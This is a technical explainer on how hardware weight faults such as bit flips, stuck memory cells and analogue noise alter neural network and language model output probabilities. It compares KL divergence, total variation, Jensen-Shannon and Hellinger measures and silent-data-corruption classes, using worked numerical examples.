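# Measuring how weight faults change a neural network's output distribution

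## Weight faults and the output distributions they change

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic on many stored numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and the computer then keeps them in memory and reads them for every input. A weight fault is an unintended change to one or more weights, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip.

Most networks assign a probability to each possible answer, so a weight fault can change those probabilities even when the network's top answer stays the same. Measuring the change involves giving the same input to the reference model, which has the intended weights, and the faulty model, which is the same network after the fault, and comparing their probabilities. The comparison usually uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive when they differ.

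### From weights to probabilities

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results become the next layer's inputs. An error in one weight therefore enters one sum directly and reaches the network's output through the computations that follow.

The last layer yields one score per possible answer. These scores are the logits, which Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, gloss as "raw, unnormalized output values". The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

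pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i and pᵢ its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a fault raises the middle logit to 1.5, the probabilities become 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, so the first answer is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

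An image classifier assigns probabilities to classes of object, while a language model assigns them to tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). At each step, a decoding rule picks the next token from the language model's distribution and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to predict the following token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

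An ordinary language model doesn't revise a token once it has generated it, so a wrong token stays in the context of every later token. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, attribute much of the fragility of such models on noisy hardware to this. They compared them with diffusion language models, which start from a masked sequence and refine it over several rounds. On a cluster of 16 analogue chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as the ordinary models.

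### How weights go wrong

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists high-energy particles and fluctuations in temperature or voltage as causes of bit flips. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) adds ageing and errors in writing to memory. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) worry particularly about old or cheap hardware because it often lacks circuits for correcting errors.

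Radiation is the easiest cause of weight faults for engineers to reproduce. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google put one of the company's AI accelerator chips in a 67 MeV proton beam to simulate low-Earth orbit. Single particles mostly upset the core logic and the on-chip memory, typically causing a wrong result with no warning. At the dose they expect in orbit, they estimate roughly one failure in 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second. That figure includes errors anywhere in the computation, so it overstates the rate for weights alone.

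People can also flip bits on purpose by using software to disturb memory cells electrically. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) did this on a commercial graphics processor (GPU), where a single flipped bit cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

Error-correcting codes stop many of these faults before they reach the network. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that the usual hardware code corrects one flipped bit per code word and detects two, but fails on three or more. Some experimenters therefore flip two bits in the same weight, because protected memory would have repaired a single flip. The second flip does slightly more damage on average. In tests by Huang and colleagues on the small language model Phi, mean accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 63.97% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92% with two.

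In memristive devices, which store a value as electrical conductance, a cell can get stuck at its high or low level. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023) report in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* that stuck cells can make up as much as 10% of an array. A cell stuck at 0 does no harm while the bit it should hold is 0, so the damage depends on the weights as well as the defect. Reading or writing one cell can also disturb its neighbours on the same line.

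Analogue in-memory computing uses conductance as the weight, without splitting the weight into bits, so nearly every weight is slightly wrong from the start. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) treats the programming error as zero-mean Gaussian noise whose size depends on the weight. A simpler, multiplicative model changes a weight w to w(1 + ηε), where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian and η sets the severity. With η = 0.05, a weight of 0.5 typically lands within 0.025 of its intended value, and a weight of zero stays at zero. Additive noise, w + ηε, would change the zero weight too.

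Real faults also cluster, as when a failed word line or a burst error affects many neighbouring bits at once. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that formulas that assume independent flips can understate the chance of damage across a whole layer.

Unlike a momentary calculation error, a weight fault puts the same wrong number into every later pass through the network until something rewrites the memory. Huang and colleagues injected both kinds of error while three language models were reading programming problems. Average accuracy was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with a flip in an intermediate value and 38.23% with a flip in a weight.

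### Why the position of the bit matters

Flipping one bit of a weight can change its value by less than 1% or by a factor of more than 10³⁸, depending on the number format and the bit's position.

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the scale) and seven hold the mantissa (the digits that refine the value within that scale). The bits of a signed 8-bit integer have ordinary binary place values, except that the top bit counts as −128.

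| Stored number | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.50390625 |
| bfloat16, 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| bfloat16, 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| bfloat16, 0.5 | second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| bfloat16, 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| signed 8-bit integer, 3 | lowest bit | 2 |
| signed 8-bit integer, 3 | top bit | −125 |

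Bacellar and colleagues generalize this contrast. Flipping bit k of an integer, counting from zero, adds or subtracts 2ᵏ. Flipping bit j of an exponent multiplies or divides the number by 2 raised to the power 2ʲ. The top exponent bit of bfloat16 has j = 7, which gives a factor of 2¹²⁸. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, the largest factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Flipping the top exponent bit of a trained weight almost always increases its magnitude, because almost all trained weights are between −2 and 2, and any floating-point number in that range has a 0 in that bit. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh found only two weights outside this range in four standard image classifiers. They note that in 32-bit floating point, the flip changes 0.1 to about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and 1.0 to infinity.

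Experiments support the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues flipped single bits of float16 intermediate values, rather than stored weights, in Phi on a yes-or-no question set. Accuracy fell to 62.79% when they flipped the top exponent bit, but stayed above 80% for every other position. They rank quantised integers as best able to recover, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. A likely reason float32 ranks above bfloat16 is that a random flip hits the exponent a quarter of the time in float32 and half the time in bfloat16. The exponent's range cannot explain this gap, because both formats have eight exponent bits.

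Integer weights do well because a bit flip can change a stored integer by only a limited amount, but that limit does not cover flips in the scale. A quantised network recovers the real weight as S(w − Z), where w is the stored integer and the whole layer usually shares one scale S and one zero-point Z. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, the flip from 3 to −125 moves the real weight from 0.03 to −1.25. A flip in S, which is a floating-point number, rescales every weight in the layer. Such a flip is rare. In a layer of a million 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, the scale and zero-point together take up about five bits in every million.

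A bounded error in a weight can still have a severe effect on the output. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random bit flips in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. The model collapsed in some trials, and replaying the flips one at a time sometimes traced the collapse to a single bit. The effect of a fault depends on how much the network relies on the weight as well as how far the weight has moved.

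### Masked, silent and detected faults

Reliability engineers sort the consequences of a fault into three classes. A fault is masked if it does not change the output. It causes silent data corruption if the system returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, and a detected unrecoverable error if it stops the program or makes it crash.

Masking is common because an error can disappear in many ways as it moves through a network. A wrong weight has no effect when the value it multiplies is zero. Mixture-of-experts models send each input through only some of their parts, so a fault in an unused part doesn't affect the output for that input. Huang and colleagues found these models notably more robust to weight faults than dense ones.

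Chai and colleagues measured how often bit flips inside running GPU instructions cause abnormal outcomes. Silent corruption or a detected error occurred in 21.7% of runs with one flip and 85.6% of runs with eight. Most of the detected errors came from corrupted addresses and register numbers. Stored weights are not used as either, so weight faults have fewer ways to crash a program, and a larger share of their abnormal outcomes should be silent corruption.

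Under a standard definition, a fault causes silent corruption if any token differs from the fault-free output. A fault that lowers the leading token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as masked because that token still leads. A divergence between the faulty and fault-free distributions would register the change.

Silent corruption ranges from obvious nonsense to errors that are hard to notice. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight while language models carried out tasks with software tools. Some faulty models repeated a single token until they hit the length limit. Others wrote fluently and issued valid commands that contained a wrong number or went to the wrong recipient.

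Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a coarse measure of changes in the output distribution. It changes only when answers switch between right and wrong, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. In tests by Rubey and colleagues on household commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average length of the model's output rose by 51%.

### Three meanings of "output distribution"

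Papers on weight faults use the phrase "output distribution" for different objects, so the meaning of a divergence between two output distributions depends on which kind of object is being compared.

"Output distribution" most often means the probabilities that softmax gives to the classes or tokens for one input, and it has that meaning below unless stated otherwise. A divergence between the distributions with and without the fault measures how far the fault has moved the model's prediction for that input, and the average over many inputs describes typical damage.

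Ahmed and Tahoori use "output distribution" to mean the spread of the raw output values across classes. To check for faulty hardware, they feed the network one special test input and summarise the scores of all the classes by their mean and standard deviation. The divergence between two such summaries ignores which class received which score. If a fault turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0, 1 and 2, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, so the divergence is zero, but the probability of the first class drops from 0.665 to 0.090. Conversely, adding 5 to every logit shifts the mean but doesn't change any probability.

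Another output distribution is the predictive distribution averaged over random faults. An experimenter computes it by making many copies of the network, each with its own random faults, and averaging the probabilities they give for the same input. This average can match the reference model even when no single copy does. If the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each, half the copies give 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, then the average is 0.5 and 0.5 and its divergence from the reference is zero. Computing the divergence for each copy first and then averaging gives a positive number. Bacellar and colleagues also average over random flips, but they average the squared error in a layer's output, so errors in opposite directions in different copies don't cancel.

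## What Kullback-Leibler divergence says about a faulty model

In 1951 Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced a measure of how well an observation distinguishes between two probability distributions. For a weight fault, these are the reference model's and the faulty model's output distributions for the same input. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each output, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by one model's probability for that output.

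### Definition and direction

If pᵢ is the reference model's probability for output i and qᵢ is the faulty model's, the two possible averages are

forward KL = KL(reference‖faulty) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

reverse KL = KL(faulty‖reference) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose an image classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a fault changes them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

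| Class | Reference | Faulty | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 | 0.0920 |

Class 1 is still the most likely, but forward KL is 0.085 nats and reverse KL is 0.092 nats. Individual terms of a KL divergence can be negative, but *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) proves that their sum never is.

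Forward and reverse KL nearly agree here because the fault changed no probability by more than a factor of two. Suppose instead that the fault almost eliminates the third class, giving probabilities of about 0.75, 0.25 and one in a million. Forward KL is then 1.06 nats and reverse KL only 0.11. Forward KL is larger because it weights the third class by its reference probability of 0.1, while reverse KL weights it by the faulty model's probability of one in a million. Swapping the two distributions, so that the fault introduces an output the reference model almost never produced, also swaps the two KL values.

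Forward KL becomes infinite if the faulty model gives zero probability to an output to which the reference model gives a nonzero probability. In exact arithmetic, softmax never produces a zero, but rounding can turn a very small probability into zero.

Researchers studying how a change affected the original model usually choose the forward direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses it for compressed models and for copies with Gaussian noise in their weights, because the aim is to measure how much the change disturbs the original model's decisions.

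### Extra code length

Forward KL also measures the average extra storage needed per output when the reference model's outputs are compressed with a code built from the faulty model's probabilities. A good compression code gives likely outputs shorter codewords, using about log₂(1/p) bits for an output of probability p. In the three-class example, the best code for the reference model's outputs averages 1.157 bits per output, while the code built from the faulty model's probabilities averages 1.280 bits for the same outputs. The difference of 0.123 bits is the forward KL of 0.085 nats converted to bits.

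The average code length is also the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. Forward KL is therefore the amount by which the fault raises the loss on data sampled from the reference model. On real data, the loss can rise by more or less than this, or fall.

### Evidence that the model has changed

Suppose an observer sees only sampled answers and wants to know which model produced them. Each answer shifts the evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the example, an answer of class 1 favors the reference model by ln(0.70/0.50), or 0.336 nats, and an answer of class 3 favors the faulty model by 0.693 nats.

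When the reference model is running, the evidence for it grows by an average of 0.085 nats per answer, which is the forward KL. When the faulty model is running, the evidence that the model has changed grows by an average of 0.092 nats per answer, which is the reverse KL. The two rates can differ far more than this. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. A single tail proves that the coin is the fair one, so the divergence in that direction is infinite. Each head only doubles the odds that it is the other coin, so the divergence in the opposite direction is one bit.

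The Chernoff-Stein lemma turns the rate of evidence into an error rate. The observer can raise a false alarm, by reporting a fault in a healthy model, or miss a real fault. If the observer holds the false-alarm rate fixed and uses the best possible test on n independent answers, the chance of missing the fault falls roughly as

miss rate ≈ exp(−n × forward KL)

Forward KL sets the miss rate, even though misses happen only when the faulty model is running, because the fixed false-alarm rate makes the test's threshold depend on the healthy model. When the healthy model is running, the evidence in its favour over a large number n of answers comes close to n × forward KL, so the threshold for passing a model can be set nearly that high. A faulty model rarely reaches this threshold by luck. Any sequence of answers that favours the healthy model by τ nats is e^τ times less probable under the faulty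 model than under the healthy one, so the chance that the faulty model produces τ nats or more of such evidence is at most e^(−τ).

For a 1% miss rate in the three-class example, the formula gives n = ln(100) / 0.085, or about 54 independent answers. The formula is asymptotic, so it describes how the miss rate falls when n is very large, and it does not account for the false-alarm rate. With false alarms held at 5%, a normal approximation gives a miss rate of about 7% after 54 answers and 1% after about 90.

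The formula is much less accurate when the limit on false alarms is stricter. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, compared it with exact values for 50 tosses of a coin. The coin landed heads either 60% of the time, corresponding to the reference model, or 25% of the time. The lemma's formula gives an approximate miss rate of one in a million. The true rate was 0.1% when they allowed 1.6% false alarms, and 9.8% when they allowed only 0.006%.

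A refinement due to Strassen brings the false-alarm rate ε back in:

ln(miss rate) ≈ −n × forward KL − √n σ Φ⁻¹(ε) − ½ ln n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the evidence per answer when the reference model is running, and Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability ε. Φ⁻¹(ε) is negative when ε is below one half, so the middle term raises the estimated miss rate. The refinement works for moderate values of ε but fails for tiny ones. Lungu and Kontoyiannis found that when ε is 0.006%, it gives a probability of 84, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

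A persistent weight fault meets one of the lemma's assumptions, because every answer comes from the same faulty distribution. But the best test requires knowing that distribution beforehand, and people testing running systems seldom do. For their tests, the lemma gives an upper limit on performance rather than a prediction of it. An engineer who can read the probabilities directly can detect the change far more easily than the observer, because a single comparison with the reference model reveals it.

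The lemma also applies when inputs vary, provided that both models receive them from the same source. The forward KL in the exponent is then averaged over inputs. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) uses such an average to score individual bits in a language model's weights, defining a bit's sensitivity as the expected KL divergence that flipping it causes.

### From one token to a whole reply

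A language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log-ratio between the reference and faulty models for a reply is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over replies from the reference model gives the chain rule:

forward KL over a reply = Σₜ E[forward KL at position t, given the preceding tokens]

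The expectation E averages over preceding tokens sampled from the reference model. The end-of-reply marker counts as a token, and positions after it contribute zero.

Small per-token divergences therefore add up over a reply. If the expected divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5 nats. A typical reply from the reference model is then about e⁵, or 148, times as probable under the reference model as under the faulty one. A reply of 10 tokens would have a divergence of only 0.1 nats, so a divergence for whole replies is hard to interpret without their length.

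Nobody can add up the terms for every possible reply, because there are infinitely many. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sample replies from the first model, compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position, and add up the results. They prove that this estimate is correct on average. Their experiments use fine-tuned models, but the proof doesn't depend on why the two models differ.

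Sampling the text from the reference model matters because the chain rule weights each context by how often that model reaches it. Consider a two-token reply that the reference model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. The fault doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, or of the second token after A, but after B it causes a divergence of 2 nats. The divergence over the whole reply is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 nats. Measuring on greedy text gives zero because greedy decoding always picks A first, while measuring on a fixed text that starts with B gives 2 nats.

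Much published work nevertheless uses greedy or fixed text. Felicio has the original model continue each prompt greedily, or takes a human-written continuation, and scores every altered copy on that text. In this method, called teacher forcing, both models see the same preceding tokens at every position. It takes little compute, is repeatable, and measures the average next-token divergence on that text. Multiplying this average by the length of a reply does not give the divergence over sampled replies, unless contexts happen to appear in the text in the same proportions as in sampled replies.

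Even the correct forward KL largely misses errors that follow from the faulty model's own token choices, because the reference model generates all the preceding tokens. Suppose a faulty model falls into one of the repetitive loops that Rubey and colleagues saw, but only after choosing an unusual token. Forward KL counts the changed probability of that token but gives hardly any weight to the loop that follows. Reverse KL includes the loop because its contexts come from the faulty model.

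The choice of text and estimator can greatly change the measured divergence. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared the total log-probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 extracts from the Pile, a large text collection. Their estimate uses squared differences, so it gives the same value in both directions. They report it in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models that divide text into different tokens. Storing weights in 4 bits changed the models by a median of 0.49 bits per byte. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.4 nats per token, compared with Felicio's median of 0.108 for models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

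Both figures concern compression, not hardware faults. The two studies used different models, texts and estimators, so the gap between the figures has no single obvious cause. Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from the Pile gave very similar values, but they did not test other kinds of text. A KL threshold derived from one procedure may be badly wrong for another.

### What merging outputs can hide

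An observer often sees less than the full output, such as a broad category instead of an exact class. Merging outputs in this way can reduce the divergence but never increase it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. It holds because, by the chain rule, the full divergence equals the divergence between the merged outputs plus the average divergence within the merged groups, and neither term can be negative.

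Merging classes 2 and 3 in the three-class example lowers forward KL only from 0.085 to 0.082 nats, because the fault raised both probabilities by similar factors. Merging classes 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.037, because class 1 lost probability and class 2 gained it. Merging can also hide a fault completely. If a fault instead changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, forward KL is 0.069 nats, but it is zero for an observer who cannot tell classes 2 and 3 apart.

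Recording only whether each sampled answer is right or wrong also merges different answers, which is one reason accuracy can miss a change in the distribution. Another is that accuracy pools answers across inputs. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one question and 0.1 to a second, and a fault swaps these probabilities. If both questions are equally common, half of all answers are "yes" before and after the fault. The divergence between the pooled distributions is therefore zero, although it is 1.76 nats for each question.

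Some merging lowers KL very little. Felicio kept the original model's 64 most probable tokens at each position and combined the rest of the vocabulary into one outcome. Using the full vocabulary instead raised KL by a median of only 0.3%.

The inequality applies when both models' sampled outputs go through the same rule. It does not cover greedy decoding, which chooses a token by comparing the probabilities themselves, so greedy outputs can still differ when KL is tiny. For example, if a fault changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, forward KL is only 0.0008 nats. Under greedy decoding, however, each model always picks a token that the other never picks, so the divergence between their choices is infinite.

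### Harm and correctness

KL compares the faulty model with the reference model and not with the truth. If the correct answer in the three-class example is class 2, the fault has raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.30. An identity in Polyanskiy and Wu's book makes the point general. The fault changes the expected loss on real data by

KL(data‖faulty) − KL(data‖reference)

which is negative when the faulty model is closer to the data. If the three classes really occur with frequencies of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for inputs of this kind, the fault lowers the loss by 0.092 nats. Felicio likewise warns that closeness to the original model and accuracy on tasks come apart.

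KL also doesn't account for what the outputs mean. Moving a given amount of probability from "big" to "large" adds as much divergence as moving it from "stop" to "go", if the starting probabilities are the same. Rubey and colleagues observed faulty models producing commands that were normal except for a wrong recipient. Such an error can come from a change at a few token positions, and averaged over a long text, that change may add less divergence than a harmless shift in style.

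A small forward KL limits how likely the faulty model is to produce any particular harmful output. By the data-processing inequality, grouping all outputs into "harmful" and "not harmful" cannot increase the divergence. If the reference model gives a harmful output a probability of 0.1% and forward KL is 0.01 nats, the faulty model can therefore give it a probability of at most about 1.35%, which is still low but about thirteen times the original. If the divergence over whole replies is 5 nats, the probability can rise from 0.1% to 99.3%.

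## Choosing between divergences and counts of changed decisions

A divergence measures how far a faulty model's output probabilities moved from the reference model's, while a count of changed decisions records how often the most probable answer changed. The count is easier to interpret because it describes what people receive from a classifier or a greedily decoded language model, and it requires only each model's top answer. But it stays at zero if a fault never changes the top answer, as in the three-class example, where the probabilities went from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

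In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class both divergences and counts of changed decisions as distance metrics, which compare a changed model with the original, whereas capability metrics such as accuracy compare a model with the correct answers. They study compression, which aims to produce a copy that behaves like the original, and a model running on unreliable memory has to meet the same standard. Their count is narrower than the changed-decision rate because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised it by 19% to 43% on three benchmarks, so two published counts may not be comparable.

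A divergence needs far more data from the reference model than a count of changed decisions does. For Llama 3, the reference logits for one standard test text fill 37 GiB, according to *Perplexity*, the guide to a measuring tool in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Storing only the most likely tokens takes much less space. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts a full distribution over 248,320 tokens at about 485 KB per position, and the 60 most likely tokens at 480 bytes.

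A divergence registers faults that a count of changed decisions would need many inputs to reveal. If a fault changes one decision in a thousand, a test on 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of finding no change. Ties between the two leading tokens also distort counts for very small faults. Logits in bfloat16 are so coarsely spaced that Felicio found exact ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps.

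Rounding affects tiny divergences too. When llama.cpp's developers compared bfloat16 and float16 copies of Llama 3, at least a tenth of the computed per-token KL values were negative, although KL divergence cannot be negative. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that converting float16 logits to bfloat16 before computing KL changed the result by 31% to 124% for models with 8-bit weights.

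### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In the three-class example, total variation is ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.20, so the fault moved a fifth of the probability. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) chose it as their main measure of compression damage in *Accuracy is Not Enough* because it can be interpreted this directly. It also limits how much the probability of any group of outputs can change. If total variation is 0.001, no category of output, harmful or otherwise, can have gained more than 0.1 percentage points.

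For one input, total variation can rule out a changed decision. Felicio proves that the top output can change only if total variation is at least half the gap between the reference model's two highest probabilities. That gap is 0.50 in the example, so a change would need a total variation of at least 0.25. The example's total variation is 0.20, so class 1 must still lead. In Felicio's compressed language models, total variation averaged over many tokens comes close to the changed-decision rate. However, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found it a poor guide when compression deleted parts of a model instead of rounding its weights.

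The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ):

JS = ½ KL(reference‖average) + ½ KL(faulty‖average)

Here the average distribution is 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the two KL terms are 0.0227 and 0.0211, and JS is 0.022 nats. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of the two models is used, and an observer sees one answer sampled from that model. JS is the average information the answer gives about which model produced it. The coin toss contains one bit of information, so JS cannot exceed one bit, or 0.693 nats.

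Published values follow several conventions. Qamar and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum of 1. *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) uses natural logarithms but still gives the upper limit as 1. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) omits the factors of one half, which doubles every value.

The Hellinger distance depends on the square roots of the probabilities:

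H = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The Hellinger distance is 0.148 in the example and always lies between 0 and 1. Its square, 0.0220, almost equals the JS of 0.0219 nats. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that JS in nats is always between 0.693 and 1 times the squared Hellinger distance, so the measures seldom differ much in how they rank two faults by size.

For small faults, total variation and Hellinger distance grow in proportion to the change in the logits, while KL and JS grow with its square. Halving a small logit error halves total variation but cuts KL to a quarter. Average KL is therefore more sensitive than average total variation to a few badly affected tokens.

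Pinsker's inequality connects the two scales:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

With a forward KL of 0.0851 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance (TV) to 0.206, just above the actual 0.20. Although the inequality is named after Pinsker, Sason and Verdú credit its proof to Csiszár and Kullback, and independently to Kemperman. The limit reaches 1, the largest possible TV, at two nats, so it is uninformative beyond that point. They also list the bound TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite KL and is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.6 nats.

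No general inequality bounds KL from above in terms of TV, because a fault can move very little probability and still produce an enormous KL. When the number of outputs is finite, forward KL is at most 4 TV² divided by the faulty model's smallest probability. In the example, this bound is 0.8 nats, over nine times the true value. In a language model, where thousands of tokens have probabilities near zero, the bound is too high to be useful.

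### When a fault drives a probability to zero

Forward KL is large when the faulty model assigns very little probability to an output that the reference model considers likely, whereas reverse KL is large when the faulty model assigns high probability to an output that the reference model considers unlikely. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) adjusts the sampling temperature of a 3-bit language model to bring it closer to the original model, and the chosen temperature depends on the divergence. Where compression had changed the top token, minimising forward KL raised the temperature, which gave the displaced token some probability back. Minimising reverse KL lowered the temperature, because a higher one also spreads probability over tokens to which the original model assigns little. Minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence kept the temperature near its original value.

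The measures separate most sharply when a fault nearly or completely removes an output. The reference probabilities below are again 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Faulty probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TV | JS | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.148 |
| 0.75, 0.25, one in a million | 1.06 | 0.108 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.227 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | infinite | 0.108 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.228 |
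| 0, 0, 1 | infinite | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.526 | 0.827 |

By total variation, the mild fault in the top row is twice as large as the one that removes class 3. By every other measure, it is smaller. Neither order is wrong, because the mild fault moves more probability but the other fault reduces the probability of class 3 to zero.

Computing KL from the logits avoids infinite values caused only by rounding. If one logit is 200 below the largest, its probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit floating point rounds to zero. The same format can represent the logarithm of that probability, about −200.

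True zeros, which arise for instance when a sampling rule discards all but the most likely tokens, need another treatment. Athmaram and colleagues mix a little of the uniform distribution into both models' probabilities, with a weight of 10⁻⁴. For the third row of the table, this gives a forward KL of 0.71 nats, while a weight of 10⁻⁸ would give 1.63. *Displacement Is Not Direction* instead sets a floor under the log-probability of a missing token, which makes the penalty large but finite. In both methods, the result depends largely on the constant the analyst chooses, so two values are comparable only if they use the same constant.

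No measure works if the logits are infinite or undefined. This happened in 10 of 12 runs when Felicio tested models in an 8-bit floating-point format. Hardware faults could also cause this, since flipping the top exponent bit can turn a weight into infinity. Leaving such runs out of an average would hide the worst faults, so an experimenter should report the number of these runs separately.

Total variation and JS can't become infinite because each has a maximum, but near that maximum they barely distinguish one severe fault from another. Suppose the reference model gives one class a probability of 0.98. If a fault lowers this to 0.01 and moves the lost probability to one other class, total variation is 0.97, JS is 0.63 nats and forward KL is 4.4 nats. If the fault lowers it to 10⁻¹⁰ instead, total variation rises only to 0.98 and JS to 0.66, but forward KL rises to 22.5. The two faults look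 the same to anyone who reads only the top answer, but someone searching for the most damaging bit in a model would want to tell them apart.

Total variation's maximum of 1 is an advantage when averaging over many faults, because it limits how much one fault can add to the mean. If 99 faults each cause a forward KL of 0.001 nats and one causes 20, the mean KL is 0.2 nats, almost all of it from the one bad fault. The mean total variation is at most about 0.032, by Pinsker's inequality for the 99 small faults and the maximum of 1 for the bad one. KL is better suited to whole replies, because its per-token values add up exactly, whereas the sum of per-token total variations is only an upper limit.

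### Corruption classes in hardware reliability

Hardware engineers usually sort faults into classes by their effect on the answer. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, defined four overlapping classes of silent data corruption for image classifiers:

- SDC-1: the top class differs from the fault-free top class.
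- SDC-5: the faulty top class is not among the five likeliest classes of the fault-free run.
- SDC-10%: the confidence in the top class changes by more than 10%.
- SDC-20%: that confidence changes by more than 20%.

Their 2025 restatement, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, describes SDC-5 only as a top class outside "the top five predicted elements", without saying which run's top five it means. The original wording resolves the ambiguity, because a top class is always among the top five of its own run.

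The percentage classes can also be read in two ways. In the three-class example, confidence in the leading class falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The relative drop is 29%, which counts as both SDC-10% and SDC-20%. In percentage points, the drop is exactly 20, which counts only as SDC-10%. The relative reading fits the 2017 definition better, because that definition refers to a percentage of the fault-free run. The fault is not SDC-1, and SDC-5 cannot occur with only three classes.

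Li and colleagues flipped one bit per run in four networks. For the three trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the SDC classes occurred at nearly the same rate. One of the three gives no confidence scores, so only SDC-1 and SDC-5 apply to it. They explain that with 1,000 classes, a fault that changes the top class will probably promote one from outside the original top five and shift the confidence by more than 20%. The fourth network chooses among only 10 classes, so a new top class usually came from the original top five. SDC-5 was therefore rare, while the confidence classes were common.

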